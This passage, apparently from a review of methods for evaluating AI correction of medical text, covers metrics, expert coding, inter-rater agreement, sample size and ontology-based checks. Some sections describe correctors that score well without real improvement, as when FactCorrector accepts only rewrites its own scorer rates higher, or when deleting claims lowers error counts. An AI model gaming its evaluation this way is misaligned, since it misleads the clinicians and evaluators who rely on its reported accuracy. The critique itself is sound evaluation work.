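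Harms were far more frequent in a clinical study, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audited AI systems that make a series of decisions about a patient and recorded what happened after a first error. Structured corrections resolved 67% to 79% of first errors, depending on the source of the cases, but new potential harm followed in 28% to 33%. Rejecting the decision without saying what was wrong resolved 16% to 32%, and such harm followed in 16% to 25%.

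The study also left some errors uncorrected. Of these, 24% were gone by the next checkpoint, and a new potentially unsafe problem followed in 16% of cases. Roughly half the harm after structured corrections might therefore have occurred anyway. The corrections themselves may have caused part of the rest, since annotators judged only 72% of them clinically valid and thought 9% introduced a new risk.

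### Support and preservation

Earlier researchers had a similar idea, that a correction should make the text agree with the evidence and leave the rest unchanged. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021) relied mainly on human raters, who judged whether each corrected sentence was intelligible, whether the evidence supported it, and whether its information had improved. For the last question, raters could also answer that the system had added unrelated information or that the original had needed no correction.

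For automatic scoring, the same study borrowed SARI from text simplification, where a system also edits an existing sentence. SARI compares the output with both the original and a reference. It calculates an F1 score for the words that the system added, another for the words that it kept, and the precision of its deletions, each averaged over sequences of one to four words:

SARI = (F1 of additions + F1 of kept words + precision of deletions) / 3

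SARI gives the uncorrected MEDEC sentence about the baseball player a much lower score than ROUGE-1 does. When SARI is computed on single words, with absent additions and deletions scored as zero, the sentence gets about 0.32, compared with 0.92 on ROUGE-1. But a system that replaced "aortic stenosis" with "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), another wrong diagnosis, would score 0.67 on SARI, because it would keep and delete exactly the right words and add the wrong ones. Replacing it with "HCM", the usual abbreviation for the correct diagnosis, would also score 0.67.

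Two studies disagree about how well SARI scores corrections. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) compared SARI and three newer metrics with human judgements on two datasets, and found SARI the most consistent and reliable. *SciFix* (2023) found that SARI did not correlate well with the accuracy of corrections, and that a wrong correction could get an extremely high score. Both findings can be true, because the first study ranked SARI against metrics designed for summarization, and the best of the four may still be poor. *SciFix* also tried a GPT-based metric, which correlated with accuracy even less well and overestimated GPT-based systems.

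Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, removed the need for a reference. Their system searches the web for evidence about a generated text and edits whatever disagrees with it. They measured attribution, the share of sentences that human raters found fully supported by the retrieved evidence, and preservation:

preservation = *I* × max(1 − *d*/*L*, 0)

*I* is 1 if raters say that the revision completely preserves the original's intent, and 0 otherwise. The edit distance *d* is the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the revision, and *L* is the original's length in characters. Gao and colleagues measured preservation as well as attribution because an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing the text with a retrieved document. They combined the two measures in a harmonic mean, as F1 combines precision and recall.

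On answers to factual questions, the 2021 system raised attribution from 35% to 48% and RARR raised it to 43%, but preservation was 10% for the 2021 system and 83% for RARR. The 2021 system, trained on single sentences, often condensed a passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, and one sentence is easier to support than several. Given a passage about an Indian pay commission, it kept only the year the commission was created. RARR changed the year of the commission's report from 2016 to 2015, as the evidence required, and changed nothing else.

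Preservation measures how much of the text changed, which is a weak guide to how much harm the edit did. In a passage about a television series, RARR replaced the original broadcaster, NBC, with MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. This four-character edit made a true claim false, yet the edit-distance part of the score would be 0.97. In another passage, RARR corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. A similar mistake in medicine would be to correct a kidney function value but keep the dose based on the old value. The preservation score would be higher if the editor left the dose unchanged than if the editor corrected it.

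### FactCorrector and the problem of marking one's own work

Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, compare factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that retrieved evidence supports, before and after correction. They summarize the change as a relative gain:

relative gain = 2 × (after − before) / (after + before)

With Llama 3.3, for example, average precision on explanations of everyday questions rose from 0.78 to 0.97, a gain of 0.22 by this formula. The published gain of 0.27 averages the gains of individual answers. Across four models, precision rose by an average of 0.21.

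FactReasoner, the program that scored these results, also finds the errors for FactCorrector. FactCorrector keeps a rewrite only if FactReasoner gives it a higher precision than the previous version, and otherwise returns the previous version, so its measured precision can hardly fall, whatever happens to the text. On a set of history answers whose precision already averaged above 89%, FactCorrector's gains with the four models were between 0 and 0.04. Four other correction methods lowered precision in 12 of 16 comparisons, as expected when there are few errors to repair and many correct claims to damage. FactCorrector may have been more careful than the other methods, but its acceptance rule could produce the same pattern.

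A small human evaluation in the same paper is more informative because annotators traced individual claims from the original answer into the correction. The 30 answers averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. FactCorrector corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims, while 26.4% remained uncorrected or received a wrong or incomplete correction. It fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct claims, partially preserved 9.2%, and did not preserve 27.7%.

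That is about 1.6 claims repaired and 1.2 correct claims lost per answer. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues present these results as a sign of effectiveness, but this trade-off would be alarming in a medical text. The size of the loss is uncertain because the answers varied widely. The categories also do not separate correct claims that disappeared from correct claims that became false. Precision would fall because of the claims that became false but ignore those that disappeared.

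### A proper use for ROUGE

ROUGE can help score corrections if it compares the corrected text with the original instead of a reference answer. A low score then means that the corrector rewrote much of the text, and if the original had few errors, most of that rewriting was unnecessary.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested this on 100 claims assumed to be true, each paired with supporting evidence and with misinformation that contradicted it. An ideal corrector would have returned every claim unchanged. With the model Mixtral, FactCorrector's outputs had an average ROUGE score of 0.89 against the originals. A model told to correct each claim from its own knowledge scored 0.15.

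An LLM judge also checked whether each output still meant the same as the original. FactCorrector and a rival system, RAC, each preserved the meaning of 87 claims, but RAC's ROUGE score was only 0.54, so much of its rewriting was apparently harmless. With Llama 3.3, FactCorrector scored 0.73 on ROUGE, but the judge rated only 60 of the 100 claims as equivalent to the originals. An evaluator who wants to count the true claims whose meaning a corrector has changed needs a check of meaning like the judge's.

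*HCMBench*, an open-source toolkit from Vectara, which sells a hallucination corrector, also uses ROUGE as a "sanity check" against drifting from the original. It combines four public datasets with several factuality checkers, which score the corrected text against its source. The toolkit also includes an "identity" corrector that returns every answer unchanged, providing the baseline that MEDEC's results lack. Vectara reports that both versions of its product beat the identity corrector by a wide margin on a majority vote of three checkers, one of which Vectara also developed. The claim-level checkers split only the corrected text into claims, so a claim that the corrector deleted is not counted.

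Low overlap with a reference answer can expose a serious failure. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) gave correction systems a summary saying that an "old" telescope image had allowed "biologists" to see distant galaxies, when the image was new and the scientists were astronomers. One system, using Google results, wrote several sentences about the telescope's purpose and concluded that it could capture images of the galaxy cluster. The response denied the claim about biologists but left out the news that the telescope had captured a new image of the cluster.

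High overlap is weak evidence that a correction worked, because a corrector can achieve it by changing nothing. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that edits only when two language models together find a strong contradiction with the evidence. On 100 news summaries, its average edit distance was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. It left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged. For the 57 summaries with hallucinations, a program estimated the probability that each contradicted a correct summary, and the average was 72% before correction and 69% after. When Xie and Ni replaced the model that plans and writes the edits, the system made no edits, which they describe as "an even more conservative editing policy".

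Xie and Ni's main comparison shows why a no-edit baseline matters. An LLM judge gave their new system 82 out of 100 for factuality, 22 points more than a version of RARR whose score they took from the earlier news study. But the uncorrected summaries scored 81, so nearly all of the apparent advantage was present before the system made any edits. In a blind comparison of 50 summaries, three human evaluators saw a larger improvement in factual reliability, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, but this is hard to reconcile with the system returning most summaries unchanged.

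### Omissions and the reward for deletion

Many evaluations count only false or unsupported statements in the corrected text, and a corrector can always lower that count by deleting claims. If the corrector in the example with 1,000 claims had deleted all 90 flagged claims, only the 15 missed errors would remain among 910 claims, a residual error rate of 1.6%. That is lower than the 2.6% for the corrector that repaired 36 errors, even though the deleting corrector repaired none and removed 45 correct claims, a content loss of 4.8%. If one of the deleted claims was a warning about a drug interaction, the shorter text could be more dangerous than the original.

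*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) studies a way of answering clinical questions that rules out invented text. A language model receives a guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. A program then copies out those lines. This method, called LINES, avoids rewriting the guideline rather than correcting errors in a rewrite, but it is a useful test case because the remaining risks lie in the selection. The model can still choose an irrelevant line or leave out the line that states an exception.

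The researchers compared LINES with three other methods. COPY prompts the model to copy out the relevant text. Safety prompts it to give the smallest set of guideline sentences that answers the question and to label each sentence, such as for safety-critical information. In JuniorDoc, one model drafts an answer from memory and a second selects guideline sentences that support, extend or correct it.

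The tests covered short acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), longer, mostly cancer-related guidelines from the Somerset NHS trust, and national guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Doctors wrote the questions for the first two sets. A language model generated the NICE questions, and experts reviewed them. The main measure of completeness was term recall, the share of medical terms in the reference answer that also appear in the output. A concept-extraction program identified the terms.

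| | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 96 | 50 | 500 |
| Average guideline length (words) | 746 | 3,153 | 5,224 |
| Model | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Term recall: LINES | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Term recall: COPY | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Term recall: Safety | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Term recall: JuniorDoc | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

LINES was best on the short guidelines and JuniorDoc on the long ones, perhaps because a draft helps the second model find the right passage among thousands of words. The low figures for Somerset probably reflect differences in wording more than missing content, because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words. The UCLH reference answers consist of lines from the guidelines, which favours any method that copies lines. Term recall against a reference answer therefore has some of the weaknesses of ROUGE.

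It also rewards length. On the UCLH questions, LINES outputs averaged 109 words and Safety outputs 45, compared with 39 for the reference answers. Term precision, the share of the output's medical terms that also occur in the reference answer, was 0.56 for LINES and 0.74 for Safety.

Three clinicians then judged the UCLH answers against the guidelines, without seeing the reference answers. They rated 85.4% of the Safety answers "very relevant", compared with 69.8% for LINES, so scoring relevance alone would have favoured Safety. But 16.7% of the Safety answers had a major omission and another 18.8% had a minor one. None of the LINES answers had a major omission, and 8.3% had a minor one. Their more common fault was surplus text, with minor additions in 22.9% of answers and major ones in 6.2%.

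One question was about how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The Safety answer gave the core treatment but left out the drug that protects the stomach from side effects, the advice on managing those side effects, and the cardiology follow-up. It would lose no points for these omissions if it were scored only by counting hallucinations.

The clinicians who gave these ratings also co-wrote the study, and they agreed unanimously about completeness on only 6 of the 12 questions that all of them rated. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of selecting line numbers. Ive and colleagues describe LINES as choosing a "minimal set" of lines, but in the published prompt they ask for the maximum number of relevant lines and tell the model to include a line when in doubt. In the Safety prompt, they ask for the smallest subset. Much of the difference in omissions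 may come from these opposite instructions. They could have tested this by giving both methods the same instruction about length.

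## How do experts code errors, and how well do they agree?

The three clinicians who judged guideline answers for Ive and colleagues often disagreed about whether an answer was complete. Some disagreements of this kind are about medicine, but written rules can settle those that arise because nobody told the coders whether a missing follow-up appointment is a major or minor omission.

Many studies give their experts little more than a scale from 1 to 5. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers from language models. Five-point scales and researcher-made rubrics were common. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty.

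### Designing a coding study

Coders can judge a whole answer, a sentence or an atomic claim. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, three experts independently judged 20 clinical claims, such as "Trifluoperazine is safe in patients with phaeochromocytoma". A coder can establish that this claim is false by looking up one antipsychotic drug and one rare tumour. If the claim appeared in a ten-sentence answer, a coder grading the whole answer would also have to decide how much one dangerous sentence should lower the grade. Counting the errors in each text, as radiologists do with scan reports, is a compromise between the two approaches.

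The error rate also depends on the unit counted. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 clinical notes containing 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 191 sentences. That is 1.47% of the sentences, but it would be 42% of the notes if each of the 191 was in a different note. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that range probably comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

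Coders also need written categories, with rules for doubtful cases. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note reads "no known allergies". One coder might record a contradiction, and another a contradiction plus an omission, since the allergy is missing. Both are reasonable, but the instructions must specify which to use. Otherwise a coder can count the same mistake as two errors in the original note and one in the corrected version, making it look as if the correction removed an error.

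Researchers should fix these categories before coding starts. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* compares six language models' advice on an eye disease. Clinicians used established questionnaires to score the answers for reliability, quality and readability, but they did not label hallucinations. The researchers therefore warn against treating the scores as an estimate of hallucination risk, and recommend that future studies check individual claims and report how well raters agree on them.

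Researchers then train the coders. Asgari and colleagues first taught theirs one to one. As the group grew, they replaced the lessons with a short online course and a questionnaire, and admitted only doctors who answered the questionnaire correctly. A pilot round is also useful. Everyone codes the same few texts, and the researchers rewrite any rules that caused disagreement.

Blinding keeps coders from favouring one system. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) had emergency physicians do a blinded comparison of physician-written and model-written summaries of the same 99 visits. The internist who audited the cardiology pipeline also worked blind. In a correction study, coders who know which text is the corrected one may expect it to be better. They still need both versions to trace each claim, so researchers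 can label the texts A and B and shuffle the order.

At least two coders should label each text independently. If they disagree, they can discuss the case or pass it to a senior colleague. Researchers have to calculate agreement before this step, because afterwards only one set of labels remains. A senior colleague who reviews only the disagreements won't see errors that both coders missed.

### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

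Raw agreement is the share of units that two coders label the same way. If almost every claim is correct, two coders can reach a high figure by approving nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*P* is the raw agreement. *E* is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

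In this invented example, two coders judge 100 claims:

| | Coder B: error | Coder B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: error** | 1 | 3 |
| **Coder A: correct** | 3 | 93 |

They agree on 94 claims, so *P* is 0.94. Each coder marks 4% of the claims as errors and 96% as correct, so

*E* = 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923

κ = (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.22

By a common rule of thumb, a kappa of 0.22 is "fair", one step above "slight". If half the claims had been wrong, and the coders had agreed on 47 errors and 47 correct claims and each flagged 3 claims that the other did not, *P* would still be 0.94 but kappa would be 0.88. When errors are rare, chance agreement is close to 1, which leaves little room above it, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. Kappa also becomes unstable, and would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42 if coder B had flagged just one more of coder A's errors.

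The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids this drop. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With *q* as the average share of claims that the two coders mark as errors,

*E* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

*E* is largest when half the claims are errors and falls towards zero as errors become rare. Here *q* is 0.04, so *E* is 0.077 and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or 0.94.

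Reporting AC1 alone would be a mistake, because when errors are rare, a high AC1 can mean only that both coders approved almost everything. A third coder who marked every claim as correct without reading any of them would agree with coder A on 96 claims. AC1 would rise to 0.96, while kappa would fall to 0.

A more useful figure is agreement on errors alone, which is twice the number of claims both coders flagged, divided by the total number of flags the two coders raised. In the example this is 2/8, or 0.25. The corresponding figure for correct claims is 186/192, or 0.97. Of the seven claims that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only one. Each coder may be missing most errors, or most of the flags may be false alarms. Someone has to examine the six disputed claims to find out.

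A study should publish all four cells of the table comparing two experts' codes, as they stood before anyone settled the disagreements. Readers can then calculate any agreement coefficient. The study should also give a confidence interval for the coefficient it reports and state how many disputed claims turned out to be errors.

### The npj Digital Medicine framework

Asgari and colleagues published their framework in *npj Digital Medicine* and described the study as, to their knowledge, the largest manual evaluation of notes written by language models. All of them worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly using transcripts of mock primary care appointments. In most experiments, a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the notes.

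Fifty doctors coded the notes, with two doctors per note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, then went through the transcript to find relevant information missing from the note. The company's platform, CREOLA, highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

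The doctors sorted hallucinations into four types:

| Type | Definition | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information that is not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denial of a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixing of topics that are unrelated in the consultation | 33 |
| Causality | A guess at the cause of a condition, without explicit support | 20 |

They sorted omissions by subject into current problems, background (medical, medication, family and social history), and information and plans. They called either kind of error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise.

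For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a risk grade borrowed from the rules for medical devices. It combines how often an error occurs, from under 1% to over 90%, with the worst harm it might do, from a minor upset for one patient to the deaths of several. (Confusingly, "major" is also a level on the harm scale, where it covers the death of one patient.)

The doctors judged 84 of the 191 hallucinations to be major (44%). They also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences as omitted (3.45%) and judged 286 of those omissions to be major (17%). Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about negations, which mostly appeared in the plan and contradicted what was said in the consultation. A reader with only the note may not be able to tell which version is true.

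They conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That holds for a single error, but the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The hallucination rate of 1.47% and the omission rate of 3.45% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of note sentences and the second is a share of transcript sentences. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

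The 1.47% figure also pools results from good and bad prompts, and from one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes, so it doesn't describe any particular system. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. A single failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

The framework is more informative for comparing versions of a system. Asgari and colleagues ran each new prompt on 25 consultations, had doctors code the notes, and compared the counts with those of an earlier prompt:

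| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New note template and style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | major: 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts before writing (3 to 5) | major: 4 → 25; minor: 5 → 29 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Revised instructions for notes in a fixed data format (6 to 11) | total: 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The extraction step made every count worse, although it had looked like a safety measure, and the coding revealed this before any patient was involved. The fall in major omissions from 61 to 0 is too large to be luck. But Asgari and colleagues present the drop in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction, and five errors are too few to support that claim. If the two prompts were equally good, there would be a 3 in 8 chance of a split at least this uneven. The researchers aimed to change one thing at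 a time, but experiment 8 differed from experiment 3 in its template, its style rules and its handling of missing information, so it is impossible to tell which change reduced the omissions.

They also claim fewer errors than doctors make, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they compare those figures with only the *major* errors in their best experiments. With minor omissions included, experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note, close to the human figure of four, and experiment 11 had 2.2.

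The article reports no kappa or other measure of agreement between the two doctors, so we don't know how often one rated an error "major" and the other rated it "minor", or how many labels depended on the senior clinician.

### MedHalu's kappa of 0.83

An earlier study, *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024), did publish a high kappa. It used GPT-3.5 to write deliberately hallucinated answers to health questions of the kind patients ask. About a quarter of the benchmark's 2,077 answers contain no hallucinations. The rest are split roughly equally among answers that contradict known facts, contradict themselves or fail to fit the question.

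Thirty people with degrees in health or medicine checked 500 of the answers, with three people assigned to each batch of 50. They had written guidelines and a video tutorial, and the batches included hidden attention checks. Agarwal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.83, which they describe as agreement "between experts and LLM-generated responses". By that description, the kappa measures whether experts recognised the planted errors. Two experts could each match the planted labels fairly well and still disagree with each other on the difficult answers.

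The kappa of 0.83 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If a quarter of the answers are free of hallucinations and the experts judge about a quarter to be so, that kappa requires about 93% accuracy in deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination. If the kappa also covers the type of hallucination, the experts must have been right about 87% of the time. But in the paper's detection test, which also had 500 answers and three experts per batch, the experts' accuracy on the three sets of questions was 81%, 73% and 59%, compared with 67%, 58% and 51% for people without medical training. Even 81% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5.

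Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may come from how hallucination is defined. One question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum, and the answer is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." MedHalu counts this as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, but a coder looking for a false statement would find none.

The kappa comes from a collection in which three quarters of the answers are wrong. Coders with the same skill would get a much lower kappa on clinical notes in which one sentence in seventy is wrong.

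### Do experts notice the errors?

Several recent studies of doctors doing ordinary tasks give reasons to doubt that experts catch the errors. Researchers usually assume they do when testing automatic metrics against expert labels.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial at a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomised 153 children to discharge documents that were either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model and then reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

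The numbers are small, but the gap between 82% and 27% is too wide to be chance. An invented symptom may surprise a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to overlook because it appears where the doctor expects a medical term. "MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. None of the discrepancies left in the final medical records was rated seriously consequential, so the missed errors were not necessarily dangerous, but they show that the amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully someone has checked a text.

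Doctors do worse when they have only the text. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a survey in which 20 emergency and trauma physicians at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians would have acted on 31 of 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%). Yesil overstates this result by writing that they fell for false abstracts "almost as often" as they accepted true ones, but there are too few ratings to rule out that they did no better than chance. They also gave true and false abstracts nearly the same marks for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88).

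Training in the limits of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

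Three blinded physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set included sound advice on three cases. If scores on those cases did not fall, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

One objection to applying these studies to expert coders is that none of the doctors was coding errors. The emergency clinicians were finishing paperwork, the German physicians had no source to compare the abstracts with, and the physicians in Pakistan were diagnosing patients under time pressure. A coder with the source open has the easier task of deciding whether a particular passage supports a particular claim. This directs attention to a single detail, such as a dose or an abbreviation, and a fluent style isn't a substitute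 for a supporting passage.

The trial in Pakistan also gives a reason to hide the verifier's verdict from coders. If doctors follow a model's wrong diagnosis, they may also follow a verifier that wrongly labels a claim "supported". The evidence is mixed, however. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. The same advice lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%.

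The reply is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would have the same doctors judge comparable texts with and without the source, and with and without the model's verdict. MedHalu's experts had a fairly narrow question and consulted trusted medical websites, but still did poorly on one set of questions. However, they had no assigned source passage, and the two-hour sessions allowed less than two and a half minutes per answer.

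Researchers can measure their coders' recall by planting known errors among the claims, including small ones such as a changed unit or a dropped "not". Adding a second coder is a weak substitute. If two coders each independently caught 27% of a certain kind of error, together they would still miss 53% of those errors.

### Cost and sample size

Suppose experts check *n* independent claims and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding even one error raises the number of claims needed:

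| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Claims needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

The paediatric trial found no seriously consequential discrepancies in 58 AI-drafted documents, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 5%. Comparisons between systems also need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a corrector cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, researchers need about 2,300 claims from each of two separate sets of answers.

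These figures assume that claims are independent, but errors in the same answer often have the same cause. If each answer contains *m* claims and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With seven claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 3,000 claims to 4,800. Asgari and colleagues' 12,999 sentences provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent sentences, because most of their experiments reused a small set of consultations.

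The figures also hold only if coders catch every error. If experts caught only 27% of errors, as with the abbreviations, they would have to check about 11,000 claims without finding an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

Asgari and colleagues paid doctors £5 per note, and an average note had 29 sentences to check against 110 in the transcript. Having two doctors code all 450 notes would have cost £4,500, excluding the senior clinician's time. Agarwal and colleagues paid US$18 an hour, or about $1,080 for 30 people working two hours each. Specialists usually charge more. At £100 an hour and two minutes per claim, having two specialists each check 3,000 claims would cost £20,000.

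Correction studies can avoid much of this work, because a program can find the sentences the corrector changed. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, only 45 of the 940 correct claims reached the rewriting model. At that rate, the corrector could have damaged about 144 of 3,000 correct claims, and experts looking for new errors could concentrate on those. They would still need to read the surrounding sentences, which may depend on what the corrector changed.

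## What can an ontology check?

Expert coding costs too much to repeat for every new version of a corrector. A program can do part of the work by looking up a text's terms in an ontology, a formal list of a field's concepts and their relations. Each concept has an identifier and one or more names. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, are two names for one concept, and an "is a" relation places that concept under heart disease. Other relations describe what a concept means. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) gives the example of fever, which in SNOMED CT has relations to "body temperature" and "above reference range".

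| Name | Contents |
|---|---|
| UMLS | About 4.2 million concepts from many medical vocabularies, with one identifier for all the names of a concept |
| SNOMED CT | Diseases, findings, procedures and body parts, for use in patient records |
| MedDRA | About 28,000 preferred terms, mainly for reporting adverse events |
| RxNorm | Standard drug names, with ingredient, strength and form |
| DrugBank | About 14,300 drugs and their interactions |

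The figures for UMLS and DrugBank come from *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026), and the figure for MedDRA comes from *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024). MedDRA is a terminology and DrugBank is a database, but a checker can use both in the same way as an ontology.

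A program can test whether an answer is faithful to its source by comparing the concepts in each. It can also test whether the answer is factually correct by comparing it with the ontology's relations, for instance to see whether two recommended drugs interact. This second test is only as reliable as the ontology.

### From words to concepts

Suppose a doctor's note reads "Pt had an MI in 2019, takes ASA, denies SOB", and a language model summarises it as "History of heart attack. On aspirin and warfarin."

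1. **Find the terms.** A program marks "MI", "ASA" and "SOB" in the note, and "heart attack", "aspirin" and "warfarin" in the summary.
2. **Link each term to a concept.** "MI" and "heart attack" both go to myocardial infarction, "ASA" to aspirin and "SOB" to shortness of breath. Linking programs usually score several candidates and keep the best one. Abdullah and colleagues' program ignores terms for which no candidate scores high enough, so nothing checks those terms.
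3. **Compare the sets.** The note contains myocardial infarction, aspirin and shortness of breath. The summary contains myocardial infarction, aspirin and warfarin.

With *S* for the set of concepts in the summary, *N* for the set in the notes, and vertical bars for the number of concepts in a set:

concept precision = |*S* ∩ *N*| / |*S*|

concept recall = |*S* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

F1 = 2 × |*S* ∩ *N*| / (|*S*| + |*N*|)

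hallucination score = |*S* − *N*| / |*S*|

*S* ∩ *N* contains the concepts that occur in both texts, and *S* − *N* contains those that occur only in the summary. The hallucination score is therefore 1 minus concept precision. In the example, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, and the hallucination score is 1/3 because warfarin occurs only in the summary.

Recall against the notes penalises any summary for being short, so evaluators often calculate recall against a reference answer instead, as Ive and colleagues did with term recall. If the concepts come from UMLS, the F1 score is also called the CUI F-score, after UMLS's "concept unique identifiers".

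These scores solve some of the problems with word overlap. A correction that uses "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" gets full credit when the reference uses "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", because both names refer to the same concept. The answer that named hepatitis A instead of *Schistosoma mansoni* scored 0.80 on ROUGE-1, but its concept precision for the diagnosis is zero.

Strict set comparison still mishandles general and specific terms. If the note says "amoxicillin" and the summary says "an antibiotic", the summary is true but contains a different concept. A checker can accept the broader term by following the "is a" relations upwards. It should not accept the opposite change, from "an antibiotic" to "amoxicillin", because that adds information.

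### The right concepts in a wrong statement

Suppose the source reads "aspirin 75 mg, no chest pain" and the output reads "aspirin 750 mg, chest pain". The output's dose is ten times too high, and it reports a symptom the patient doesn't have. But both texts contain the same two concepts, aspirin and chest pain, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1 and the hallucination score is 0.

The same thing happens whenever an error changes what the text says about a concept and leaves the concept in place:

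| What changes | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | No chest pain | Chest pain |
| Dose | Aspirin 75 mg | Aspirin 750 mg |
| Time | Stroke ten years ago | Stroke this morning |
| Person | Mother had breast cancer | Patient had breast cancer |
| Relation | Penicillin caused a rash; ibuprofen did not | Ibuprofen caused a rash; penicillin did not |

This is a serious weakness when scoring corrections, because many of the errors a corrector has to repair are of these kinds. The negations that worried Asgari and colleagues most would often leave the set of concepts unchanged, and changing 170 beats per minute to 175 would too.

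One common remedy, used by Abdullah and colleagues, is to detect negated terms and leave them out of the sets. The source's set then contains only aspirin, the output's set contains aspirin and chest pain, and the hallucination score rises to 1/2. But the remedy doesn't work for the reverse error. If the source says "chest pain" and the output says "no chest pain", the output's set contains only aspirin, which is also in the source's set. The hallucination score is 0, and the false denial looks like an omission.

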